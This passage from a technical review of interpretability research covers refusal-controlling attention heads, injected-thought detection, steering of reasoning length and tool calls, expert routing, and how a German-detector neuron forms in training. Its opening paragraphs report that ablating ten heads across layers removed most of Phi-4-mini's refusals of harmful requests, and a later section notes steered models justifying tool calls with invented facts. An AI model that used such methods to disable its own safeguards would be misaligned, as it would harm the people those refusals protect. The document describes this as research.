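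The trigger head alone has much less influence on actual responses. Human raters judged Phi-4-mini's answers to harmful requests without knowing which intervention Frank had used. The unmodified model refused all 33 requests, and the model without its trigger head refused 32. Changing a group of heads within one layer left 30 refusals, but changing ten heads spread across several layers left only eight. In Gemma 2 2B, even changing a group of heads had little effect, and an automated count found 29 refusals out of 30.

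Control over refusal in Phi-4-mini therefore seems to be spread over several layers, with no single head able to turn refusal off. The number of heads can't fully explain the large drop, because a different group of 26 heads had a smaller effect than the ten. But Frank didn't test ten random heads for comparison, and the raters recorded only whether each response was a refusal, so some of the drop could reflect damaged answers.

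## Detecting an injected thought and the default answer "no"

In the cases so far, the detector responds to something in the prompt, such as a name, a language or a dangerous request. Researchers can also change the model's activations directly and ask the model whether it detects the change. The prompt is the same whether or not they changed the activations, so the model can't get the answer from the text.

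Lindsey (2026) introduced this test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using Anthropic's Claude models. To find a direction for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. In the test prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. Meanwhile, Lindsey added the bread direction to the residual stream.

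A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. Much stronger injections garbled its answers. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected thought.

### Detecting and naming

Naming the injected concept may be easy, because adding a direction for bread near the output raises the score of the word "bread". Detection is harder to explain, because bread has no obvious connection to the answer "yes".

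*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* measured detection and naming separately in Gemma3-27B, an open model with 62 layers. To test naming alone, the researchers started the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought and let it fill in the concept. Detection worked best when they injected the concept in the middle layers, while naming kept improving as they injected it closer to the last layers. The two abilities therefore seem to depend on mostly separate mechanisms.

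In the main experiment, the researchers injected vectors for 500 concepts at layer 37, each at four times its measured length. The model reported an injection in 38% of these trials on average, and in 0% of trials without one. Detection varied widely between concepts. The model detected 55 of them at least 90% of the time, including "garlic" every time, and never detected 63 others, including "silk".

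The 0% false-positive rate holds for trials numbered 1 to 10 with the standard prompt. Labelling a trial "Trial 30" reliably made the model report a thought about apples, and prompts that hinted at what an injection is like also produced false reports.

### Simpler explanations

An injection might just make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found this effect in Llama 3.1 8B. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, injections raised the score of "Yes" as much on factual questions whose correct answer is "no" as on the question about injected thoughts. Lindsey ran a similar control on Claude Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions.

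The evidence for Gemma3-27B is less direct. If detection depended on a single "yes" direction, a vector that triggers detection should no longer do so when its sign is reversed. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between the two concept vectors, once with each sign. Both signs triggered detection in 23% of pairs, which a single direction can't explain.

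The model might also be detecting anything unusual, whatever its source. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injections too. When "the prompt" and "an injection" were offered as separate answers, Llama, Qwen and Gemma3-27B all failed to tell them apart reliably. This is a serious problem for the claim that models observe their own states, but a smaller problem for the claim that they contain a switch, because a general detector of irregularities could still set a gate.

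### Evidence carriers and gate features

To find the components behind detection, the researchers ablated them one at a time during an injection, replacing each component's output with its average from runs without an injection. Ablating the MLP in layer 45 lowered detection the most, from 39.0% to 24.2%. Ablating whole attention layers had little effect.

They then studied the MLPs with transcoders, separately trained tools that approximate an MLP's output as a sum of features. Two groups of features stood out:

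- **Gate features** promote the answer "No". The researchers selected the 200 that did so most strongly, which were in layers 45 to 61. Many of them are also active on ordinary text just before a "no", as in "can't say no". They are typically most active without an injection and become less active as its strength grows, even if its direction is reversed.
- **Evidence carriers** become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gate features. There are hundreds of thousands of them, most commonly in layer 38, immediately after the injection. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geology when the concept is granite, while others respond to interjections in informal text.

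The model answers "No" unless the evidence carriers suppress the gates enough. Together, the carriers and gates form a default circuit, like the one proposed for Claude's default refusal when asked about unfamiliar names.

The researchers tested each group of features in two ways. They reset the features to their no-injection values during an injection, which turns the gates back on. They also copied the features' values from injected runs into normal runs.

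| Features | Detection after resetting them | Highest detection after copying them into normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 gate features | 10.1% (from 39.5%) | 25.1% |
| About 441,000 evidence carriers | 13.8% (from 38.6%) | 10.5% |

A small set of gates has a large effect in both directions, whereas the carriers matter only in very large numbers. A direct influence on the answer isn't enough to explain this result. The researchers chose the gates because they promote "No", so some effect on the answer was likely, but the 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes" had almost no effect in either test.

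Resetting the carriers also roughly doubled the activity of the top-ranked gate, a feature in layer 45, even for "monuments", a concept the model never detected. The researchers suggest that detection fails when the carriers suppress the gates too little. However, this one gate's activity is a poor predictor of what the model will report. Its correlation with detection is only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation, while its correlation with injection strength is much stronger, at −0.85.

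### The effect of preference training

The base version of Gemma3-27B claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. To find out when models learn to tell the difference, the researchers tested published versions of OLMo-3.1-32B from successive stages of training. Neither the base model nor the version after supervised fine-tuning could do it. The ability first appeared after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected:

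loss = −log σ(β × (gain on preferred answer − gain on rejected answer))

Each gain is the increase in the answer's log-probability relative to the starting model, σ is the S-shaped function used in the attention gates above, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. Supervised fine-tuning makes the example answers more likely without comparing them with worse ones.

The researchers then trained the supervised version of OLMo in several ways, each using the same 5,000 pairs. The table shows the detection rate minus the false-positive rate.

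| Further training | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the starting model as a reference | +12.8 |
| A different loss that compares the answers | +14.3 |
| Supervised training on preferred answers | −13.5 |
| DPO with preferences assigned at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with preferences reversed | −21.8 |

The contrast between the answers matters much more than their subject, and the preferences have to be in the right direction. Training on any single type of data, including mathematics or code, gave a positive difference of 3.8 to 14.9 points.

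The effect is modest, and raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 eliminated it. The standard DPO run both detected and named the concept in only 7% of injected trials. The best similar run on Gemma's base model reached +4.6 points, compared with +38.2 for Google's chat version.

In OLMo's published versions, DPO reduced false positives to about zero. Preference training may therefore teach the model a default "No" that an injection can interrupt. But the researchers traced the gates only in Gemma, where the top gate responded to injections much less in the base model than in the chat model. They did not show that preference training builds these gates.

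### Signals hidden by the default answer

*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model's most likely answer was "no" whether or not a thought had been injected, even though the injection was detectable in its intermediate layers. According to the summary in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection works.

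Removing the refusal directions from Gemma3-27B had a similar effect. At half the usual injection strength, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. Chat models often learn to deny having thoughts, which probably also suppresses correct reports of injected ones. The gates still responded to injections afterwards, so they don't depend on the refusal directions.

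The largest improvement came from adding one trained, fixed vector to the MLP output at layer 29. After training with 400 concepts, the vector raised detection on 100 others by 74.7 percentage points with no false positives. The paper writes this as "+75%", but it means percentage points, since it also writes "+53%" for the rise from 10.8% to 63.8%. The vector is the same with and without an injection, so it can't identify injections by itself. It must work by making the model respond more to a difference that is already there.

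This vector did not improve self-knowledge in general. When researchers wrote part of the model's reply for it, the model recognised this 16% of the time with the vector and 36% without it. On two sets of test questions, the model was also less likely with the vector to mention a hint that had changed its answer.

### Gate heads and router heads

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, asked models whether there was an injection and, if so, where. Their prompt listed ten words with labels such as 0 to 9. They added a concept vector at one of the words or changed nothing, and the model answered with a label or "none". Only the first token of the answer counted, so the model couldn't draw on anything it had already written.

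Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B identified the right position in 54%, 44% and 66% of injected trials, respectively, compared with 10% for random guessing. These figures are for concepts that the researchers selected because the models located them well. The injections were also large, at three to six times the length of the original activation.

The researchers looked for attention heads whose outputs at the end of the prompt affect the answer. In the middle layers of each model, they used a trained search to find 32 *gate heads* that affect whether the model reports any position. They ran the search separately for turning reports on and for turning them off, and the two sets shared 16 to 18 heads. One or two *router heads* in a later layer affect which position the model reports.

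The researchers tested how these heads work together by copying the heads' outputs between runs with and without an injection. The table shows how often the model reported any position, right or wrong.

| Run | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| No injection, router heads from an injected run | 14.1% | 42.7% | 9.8% |
| No injection, gate heads from an injected run | 36.2% | 67.7% | 42.7% |
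| No injection, both from injected runs | 50.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| Injection | 62.3% | 74.7% | 76.2% |
| Injection, gate heads reset | 18.5% | 39.3% | 19.3% |

The gate heads clearly have more influence than the router heads on whether the model reports a position. When the two groups carried signals from injections at different positions, the model named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. The two groups' roles are least distinct in Llama, where only about half of the position reports named the router heads' position.

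The two signals might add up rather than interact through gating, as Zou and colleagues describe. In Llama, the router signal alone adds 5.5 points to the reporting rate and the gate signal alone adds 30.5. Together they add 36.5, close to the sum of 36. The combined effect exceeds the sum by about 11 points in Qwen and 21 in Gemma. A gate could produce this surplus, but so could two fixed contributions that exceed the score for "none" only when both are present.

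### Many detectors and a late gate

The two studies find gates in different kinds of components, probably partly because their tasks differ. In the Gemma3-27B experiment, the injected vector is present at the position where the answer begins, so MLPs there can respond to it directly. In the ten-word task, attention has to carry the signal from an earlier word. Zou and colleagues did not study MLPs. Their gate heads promote a report when they carry a signal, whereas the gate features in Gemma3-27B block reports by default.

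Both studies suggest that detection is selective. Zou and colleagues found that random vectors of the same length did not increase position reports, which they take as evidence against a general anomaly detector. Models also fail to locate many real concepts. In one test, Qwen3-4B located its low-accuracy concepts only 1.7% of the time. The gate heads' queries also matched the changes caused by easily located concepts more closely than those caused by low-accuracy concepts, even though the changes from easily located concepts were only slightly larger. Several detectors that each cover certain directions would explain these results better than one detector that responds to any large disturbance.

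The circuit in Gemma3-27B is a poor example of a simple early switch because its detector is spread over hundreds of thousands of features and its gates are in the last 17 layers. It does better on two of the four tests for a switch, because the same gates serve many different concepts and changing them affects the answer in both directions.

The comparison is weakest for the gated computation, because the gates act largely on the choice between "Yes" and "No" and have little processing left to control. When the researchers supplied the "Yes" themselves, the model named the right concept in 58% of trials, and in 46% after they turned the gates back on. The model therefore keeps most of its ability to name the concept when the gates are on, and the gates mainly determine whether it reports a thought at all.

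## Early signals that set how long a model reasons and which parts run

The switches described so far don't reduce the computation a dense model does on each token. A model can still do less computation overall if it writes fewer tokens, since each token takes another pass through the network, or if its architecture lets it skip some blocks.

Before they answer, reasoning models write out their working, often thousands of tokens, between a marker that opens the reasoning and one that closes it. They tend to write more on harder questions. An early signal might set the length of the reasoning in advance, or it might only predict a length that the model determines as it writes.

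### Predicting length from the question

In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict the number of reasoning tokens from activations at the opening marker, before the model had written anything. They used questions from MATH, a set of competition problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. On held-out questions, the predictions had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the true counts across models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The correlation for one model was 0.84, so its probe accounted for about 71% of the variation in length. The predictions were better from deeper layers, so the signal appears early in the text but not early in the network.

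These models all come from the Qwen family. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B, though these are ordinary chat models and their responses were capped at 1,024 tokens. A linear probe at the end of the prompt predicted total response length better than a constant guess in every reported combination of model and dataset.

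On grade-school maths problems, the probe for Llama mispredicted the length of the answer by 42.3 tokens on average, compared with 58.7 for a constant guess. A regression on the prompt's length and word frequencies was off by 50.5, so these simple features were enough to get about half of the probe's improvement over the constant guess. The lowest possible error was well above zero, because the length of Llama's answers to the same question varied by 30 to 35 tokens between attempts.

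The signal may reflect how hard a question looks. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compared how hard students found maths contest problems with how often the model solved them. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on its highest reasoning setting, probes on the prompt predicted the students' difficulty with a rank correlation of 0.83, but the model's own success rate with only 0.40. The model also reasoned for longer on problems that students found harder, even when it could solve them reliably. If reasoning length depends on this signal, the model will use extra tokens on problems that only look hard.

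### Steering the length

Sheng and colleagues also looked for a direction that controls reasoning length. They subtracted the average activation for the easiest MATH questions from the average for each harder level. The four vectors pointed in almost the same direction (cosines of about 0.99), and their magnitudes grew roughly in proportion to the extra reasoning tokens the model used. They then added the average of these vectors, r, to the activations, h → h + λr, with λ between −0.2 and 0.2. The table shows the results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

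| Model | Tokens (accuracy) at λ = −0.2 | Unsteered | λ = +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,022 (6%) | 6,998 (34%) | 8,380 (40%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 886 (15%) | 6,366 (51%) | 5,137 (50%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 266 (17%) | 5,881 (56%) | 7,274 (54%) |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490 (48%) | 8,088 (61%) | 9,863 (56%) |

Negative steering shortened the reasoning in every model, and positive steering lengthened it in all but the 14B model. But at −0.2, the accuracy of the three R1-Distill models was below the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions, so steering at that strength probably damaged the answers as well as shortening the reasoning. Failed responses may also inflate the longer averages. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) points out that steering towards longer text can make more responses fail, and that the failed ones can be disproportionately long.

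Sheng and colleagues added the vector at every layer and every token position. At a λ of 0.2, each addition is a fifth of the natural difference between hard and easy questions. If the additions persist in the residual stream, they add up to the full difference after five layers.

The proposed explanation is that the signal controls how long the model reasons by changing the score of the marker that ends the reasoning. Negative steering raised this marker's score and positive steering lowered it, with much smaller effects on randomly chosen tokens. A direct effect on the output would not disqualify the signal as a switch in this case, because the model stops reasoning once it writes the marker.

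Sheng and colleagues argue that the change in the marker's score is a result of planning and not its cause, because changing the score by hand worked badly. Multiplying it by 0.8 made the 1.5B model reason for about 16,000 tokens and answer almost nothing correctly. But this comparison is crude, because the effect of multiplying depends on how large the score is. If the score is 30 when the model is ready to stop, multiplying by 0.8 subtracts 6 and divides the odds of stopping by about 400, whereas a score of 5 would drop by only 1. Adding a small constant to the score would be a fairer imitation of steering.

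Merzouk and colleagues found a length direction in Llama as well. Adding it at layer 24 changed the average answer length from 227 tokens to between 155 and 283. They didn't test a random direction or measure accuracy, and they call it an open question whether the model's own computation uses the estimate.

### One plan or many decisions to stop

Both teams kept steering while the model wrote, so the steering experiments do not show that the model sets the length at the end of the question. A signal that acts throughout the reasoning could give the same result even if the model set no length in advance.

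Suppose a model has a 1 in 8 chance of stopping each time it reaches a possible answer. It will reach eight answers on average. A constant push that doubles the odds of stopping raises the chance to 2 in 9 and lowers the average to 4.5. If the chance of stopping is lower on hard questions, a probe that estimates difficulty from the question will also predict the length of the reasoning, even though nothing in the model represents a number of tokens.

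In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, including Olmo 3, which is outside the Qwen family. In 84% to 89% of responses, the model proposed only one answer, but it proposed that answer five to nine times on average before stopping.

To find a signal for stopping, the researchers interrupted the reasoning after each proposal and had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They took the average difference between the model's activations for high and low ratings. Adding this difference to the activations at a proposal lowered the probability that the next word would be "Wait" or a similar word by 22 to 34 percentage points, and subtracting it raised the probability by 36 to 42 points. When they kept adding it from a proposal partway through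 the reasoning, the model made 4.2 fewer proposals and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens, with little loss of accuracy. When they subtracted it instead, the model made up to 4.75 more proposals and wrote about 2,500 more tokens.

Confidence therefore seems to be one input to the model's repeated decision about whether to stop. It can't be the only input, because within a response the stated confidence ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with whether the model stopped, when the highest possible value was 0.57.

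Merzouk and colleagues' probe results also suggest that the length changes during generation. In 13 of 20 model-dataset combinations, reading the activations at every token predicted the remaining length better than counting down from the first estimate. In Qwen3-4B, the estimate jumped by about 73 tokens at the word "Wait", although the probe may simply have learned to react to that word.

A direct test of planning would change the signal only at the end of the question. If copying the activation from a hard question into an easy one made the reasoning longer, the early signal would affect the length of the reasoning as well as predict it.

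A reasoning model also selects the kind of step to take next, such as checking a result or backtracking. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested whether this selection could explain why reasoning models outperform the base models they come from. In their hybrid, the base model writes the text, and the reasoning model's activations determine when to add one of 5 to 15 vectors, each inducing one kind of step.

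For four models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, the hybrid recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap while steering 5% to 12% of tokens. In two of these models, choosing the vector at random cut recovery from about 77% to 20–28%. Adding vectors at random positions cut it to −8% in the smaller model and 28% in the larger one, so recovery also depends on when the vectors are added.

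The hybrid did much worse for models trained to imitate another model's reasoning. The paper reports 11% recovery, but the results for its four imitation-trained models average about 8%. The higher figure apparently includes QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. The hybrid also needs the reasoning model running alongside it, so it saves no computation. The results show that a small set of signals, set at the right moments, can bring out reasoning that some base models already support.

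### A reasoning mode set by the prompt

Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a more obvious switch. A few tokens in the prompt's template set whether the model reasons at length or answers directly. To turn reasoning off, the template inserts an empty reasoning block, as if the model had already finished reasoning.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured the difference on 90 problems from AIME, an American maths competition. With the empty block, Qwen3-8B solved 17% of the problems and wrote about 2,700 tokens on each. With reasoning on, it solved 74%. Qwen3 models wrote 16,000 to 18,000 tokens per problem in that mode.

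The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning with reasoning turned off. Its accuracy rose to 43% and its responses grew to about 7,200 tokens. Its activations also moved 56% of the way towards the reasoning mode along the direction that separates the modes. During generation, the researchers reset the activations to the original model's values within an eight-dimensional space associated with the modes. This removed 75% of the gain in accuracy. Training had apparently restored much of the reasoning mode that the template was meant to turn off.

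A side effect supports this reading. When the researchers tripled the change in the weights, 51% of responses contained a marker that closes a reasoning section, even though the model had never opened one. Across the models with amplified changes, the marker typically came 91% of the way through the response, compared with 92% in normal reasoning.

Zhu and colleagues traced the closed state to a small set of attention heads that attend to the empty block. Here an early signal sets the amount of computation, but the signal comes from the template, so the model doesn't have to infer that amount from the question. The heads can also attend to the block again at every later token, so the mode need not persist as a single stored value.

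### Deciding on a tool call before reasoning

Many models can also call tools, such as a search engine or a weather service. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) asked in *Therefore I am. I Think* whether a model decides to call a tool before or during its visible reasoning. They trained probes on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, using two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, in which only some requests need a tool.

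Just before the first reasoning token, the best probes predicted the eventual choice with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The AUROC dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and approached 1 by the end. The probe's predictions at the start and end matched more than 80% of the time.

These scores are weaker evidence of a decision than they seem. The prompt lists the available tools, and a competent model has to represent whether any of them fits the request. A probe could detect that fit and predict the choice before the model has made it. In the BFCL test, the probe could also rely on differences in style, because the two kinds of request come from separate parts of the benchmark and may be written differently. Testing the probe on prompts where the model makes the wrong choice would better show whether it detects the fit or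 the decision.

The causal evidence comes from steering. The researchers took the average difference between activations before tool calls and activations before other responses, and added or subtracted this difference while the model read the prompt and wrote its response. The table shows how often steering at the highest strength changed whether the model called a tool, with 100 requests per test.

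| Model and benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction of similar length from an unrelated true-or-false task never changed the choice. This is a better control than a random direction because it also carries meaning. However, the strength is a problem because the highest setting was 12 times the natural difference, or 30 times for GLM on BFCL. At 4 times, Qwen's choice changed in only 6% to 16% of cases.

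With reasoning turned off, steering at the highest strength changed Qwen's choice in 18% to 29% of cases, less often than with reasoning on. If the early signal alone had determined the choice, reasoning should have made little difference. Some of the effect seems to build up as the model writes, either through the text it produces or through repeated steering.

In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool could set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music, but when steered towards a tool call, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. In many of the calls induced by steering, the model's reasoning justified the call with invented facts or intentions.

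Steering usually made the reasoning longer. When the researchers suppressed tool calls in GLM on BFCL, average reasoning length in the cases that changed grew from 623 to 1,262 tokens. But length often rose whether they suppressed or induced calls, and in Qwen it stayed about the same when the model resisted an induced call. The signal therefore doesn't set the amount of reasoning. The extra tokens more likely come from a conflict between the added signal and the prompt.

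### Routers in mixture-of-experts models

Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS-20B out of their steering tests because it is a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each layer of such a model has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token.

The router multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to give every expert a score, and only the k experts with the highest scores run. Suppose there are four experts with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and k is 2. Experts 1 and 2 run. In a common version, a softmax over their two scores sets their weights:

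e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73 and e¹ / (e² + e¹) = 0.27

The layer's output is 0.73 times the output of expert 1 plus 0.27 times the output of expert 2. If an earlier signal raises the third score from 0.5 to 1.1, expert 3 replaces expert 2, which then performs no multiplications.

Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and runs 8 of them per token. In each layer, the router needs about 262,000 multiplications per token, while the 8 experts need about 38 million and all 128 would need about 604 million. The router avoids about 94% of the possible expert computation and uses less than 1% as much computation as the experts it runs.

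Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, examined which part of the residual stream determines the router's choice of expert. Because the router is a single matrix, they could split the stream exactly into a part that affects the router's scores and a perpendicular part that can't. They then trained probes on each part in six models to predict the highest-scoring expert.

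| Part of the residual stream | Expert at this layer | Expert at the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Visible to the router | About 99% | About 35% |
| Invisible to the router | About 67% | About 65–75% |

The information that determines routing at one layer predicts routing at the next layer poorly. Ye and colleagues conclude that each layer's experts turn the part invisible to the router into a new routing signal for the next layer. Routers are switches by design, but the model makes a new routing choice for every token at every layer.

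The paper's claim that the visible part has almost no information about the next choice is too strong. With 32 to 128 experts, uniform guessing would be right 1% to 3% of the time, far less than the 35% achieved using the visible part. The visible part is also much smaller than the rest, with at most 128 of 2,048 dimensions in Qwen3-30B-A3B, so it would probably predict less even if the model spread its information evenly across dimensions. A random part of the same size would be a useful comparison.

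The routing signal has little to do with the language detectors discussed earlier. In the middle layers, information about the language, the exact token and its position is mostly in the part of the hidden state that doesn't affect the router. In GPT-OSS-20B, tokens that take the same route through layers 8 to 16 tend to share a meaning, such as "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents. No single choice of expert is that specific, so the meaning appears only in the sequence of choices.

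### Which switches save computation

A router selects which experts run, but not how many. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses eight experts per layer for every token, whether it is a comma or part of the hardest step of a proof, because its designers fixed that number in advance. The table compares this routing with signals in models whose work per token doesn't depend on a switch.

| Signal | What it changes | Does it decide the amount of computation? |
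|---|---|---|
| Familiar name | Whether the model answers or refuses | Only through the length of the reply |
| Length estimate at the end of the question | Nothing shown on its own | Unknown; it predicts the amount |
| Confidence at a proposed answer | Whether the model stops or continues | Partly, at each proposal |
| Empty reasoning block | Whether the model reasons at length | Yes, by a factor of about six |
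| Tool-call signal | Whether the model calls a tool | Only indirectly |
| Expert router | Which blocks run | No, the number is fixed |

An outside program can also turn a prediction into a decision. Lugoloobi and colleagues built one that reads each model's chance of success from its activations on the question and sends the question to the model with the highest value of

chance of success − λ × cost

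where λ sets how much cost matters. With λ at 0.2, a small model with a 0.85 chance at a cost of 0.1 scores 0.83 and beats a large one with a 0.95 chance at a cost of 1, which scores 0.75. If the small model's chance falls to 0.4, the large one wins. On MATH, this program matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting for about 70% less money.

The savings depend on how well the probes predict success, and their predictions get worse when the model reasons for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probes' AUROC fell from 0.78 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.64 at the highest, where avoiding an unnecessary run would save the most.

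## How switches form in training

Most of the experiments so far examined finished models. A finished model may contain both a detector and a gated computation, but it doesn't show which formed first or why training connected them. To find out, researchers use *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved during training.

### A German detector in a small model

*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) follows one switch through the training of Pythia 70M, the smallest Pythia model in the earlier search for language neurons. Its detector is neuron 669 in layer 3, which is active on German text. Neurons in later layers recognise common German trigrams (sequences of three tokens) and help the model complete them, but only when neuron 669 is active.

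As in the earlier search, the researchers used single-neuron probes on European Parliament text to find the detector. Neuron 669 reached an F1 score of 0.97, where 1 means a detector identifies all the German text and never flags English as German.

Removing the neuron can harm German predictions in two ways. Its output may directly raise the scores of German words (its *direct effect*), or it may change what later layers compute (its *indirect effect*). A switch has to work through the indirect effect. To measure the direct effect, Quirke and colleagues fixed the neuron at its average value on English text and held all later components at their original values. To measure the indirect effect, they left the neuron alone and gave the later components the values they take when it is removed.

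The neuron affects predictions both directly and through later layers. It directly raises the scores of common German words and leaves those of common English words almost unchanged. For the 189 trigrams, most of the harm from removing the neuron comes through later layers. But the researchers chose these trigrams because they depend heavily on the neuron, mainly through those layers, so they aren't typical German sequences.

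### From separate parts to a switch

The detector and the trigrams appeared at about the same time, long before the model connected them.

| Checkpoint | Finding |
|---|---|
| About 10 | The model learns to complete almost all the trigrams, and many neurons become accurate German detectors |
| 13 | Neuron 669 reaches an F1 score of 0.9 |
| 20 | Removing it raises the loss on ordinary German text by 0.4% |
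| 30 | Its F1 score reaches 0.97, but removing it has hardly affected the trigrams up to this point |
| 100 | Removing it raises the loss on ordinary German text by over 10% |
| End of training | Removing it more than doubles the loss on the trigrams |

Quirke and colleagues call the result a *second-order circuit*, meaning a circuit made from parts that already existed. The growing effect on ordinary German text matters because it doesn't depend on the choice of trigrams.

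Removing neuron 669 might have had little effect at first because other German detectors compensated for its loss. At some point in training, 229 neurons detected German accurately, with F1 scores of at least 0.85. But most of them stopped detecting it between checkpoints 10 and 15, and the trigrams came to depend on neuron 669 only after checkpoint 30. Removing all the remaining detectors together at checkpoint 20 would be a better test, since the study reports the effects of removing them one at a time.

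It is unclear why the model learned so many detectors and then lost most of them. Removing any one of them usually had no noticeable effect. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) summarises work which found that models mostly learn how common individual words are early in training, and that their predictions reflect longer sequences only later. A rough German signal would help at that early stage by raising the scores of frequent German words, so the detector would be useful before any trigram depended on it.

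The two parts may also have appeared together because of something that affected the whole model. Around checkpoint 10, the model improved quickly on English as well as German. Quirke and colleagues suggest that this could partly reflect the learning-rate warm-up, an initial period in which weight updates steadily get larger.

The later connection formed gradually, which is hard to reconcile with theories in which abilities arrive suddenly. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) assumes that the last step in forming a circuit needs all its parts to line up at once, although parts that are useful on their own can form earlier. The German case fits the claim about parts forming earlier better than the claim about the last step. Still, an average over 189 trigrams could hide sudden changes if each trigram became connected at a different time.

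### Why connect them at all?

Connecting the detector to the trigrams did not make the model better at completing them. The loss on the trigrams fell sharply around checkpoint 10 and then barely improved, while the model's completions kept growing more dependent on the detector. Training changes weights to reduce the loss, so it is puzzling that the connection formed.

The threshold neuron described earlier shows how this could happen. Suppose a trigram neuron starts with a threshold of 2 and no input from the German detector. A match of 3 gives an output of 3 − 2 = 1. Later, the threshold rises to 4 and the detector adds 2 on German text, so the output is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. Predictions on German text stay the same, but removing the detector now reduces the output to 0.

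If English text happens to produce the same match of 3, the early neuron still outputs 1, which adds noise, but the later one outputs 0. Any benefit from the gate would therefore appear mainly on text that isn't German. The trigram test can't detect it because all its prompts are German.

Quirke and colleagues speculate that a model has to store so many rarely needed word sequences that their directions probably overlap, so unrelated text can partly activate them. They did not test this.

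A language signal could also become more useful as languages share more of the model's computation. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) describes how BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, shifts from language-specific to shared neurons during training. This shift might help explain why the detector's effect on ordinary text grows, but not why German trigrams would need a gate.

### What theory says about interference

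Representing more features than there are dimensions is called *superposition*. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much noise this causes when the features have random directions. If k features are active in a vector with d dimensions, a neuron that reads one feature with a signal of 1 receives noise of about √(k/d) from the others.

Suppressing irrelevant features can make other neurons more accurate. A neuron that should fire only when two features are both present can add their signals. The sum is 2 when both are present and 1 when only one is, so a natural threshold is 1.5. With 500 dimensions and 50 active features, the paper's formula implies that the neuron will fire wrongly about 13% of the time when only one of its two features is present. With ten active features, the error rate is below 1%. A gate that keeps German sequences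 inactive on English text reduces the number of active features, so all the other neurons reading the vector make fewer mistakes.

The model can also be smaller when fewer features are active. Li and colleagues show that when k of m features are active, and k is a small fraction of m, the width needed to compute every such pair correctly grows roughly in proportion to k log m, so halving k roughly halves the required width.

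Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of logical problems, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. The same neurons can represent exponentially more. Their method for approaching this limit works best when very few inputs are active, because the resources it needs include a factor of v × 2ᵛ for v active inputs. Going from two active inputs to four multiplies that factor by eight.

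One method sends inputs through separate "computational channels" for different outputs, and later work found similar channels in small trained networks. But these channels are fixed by the weights, so they don't open and close in response to a detector the way a gate does.

The theory makes the interference explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that the German gate formed during training for this reason. The directions in trained models aren't random, and some interference may remain where it does little harm. A simple check is to count how often the trigram neurons fire on English text at each checkpoint. If the explanation is right, these false activations should become rarer after checkpoint 30.

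### Training a model to need a gate

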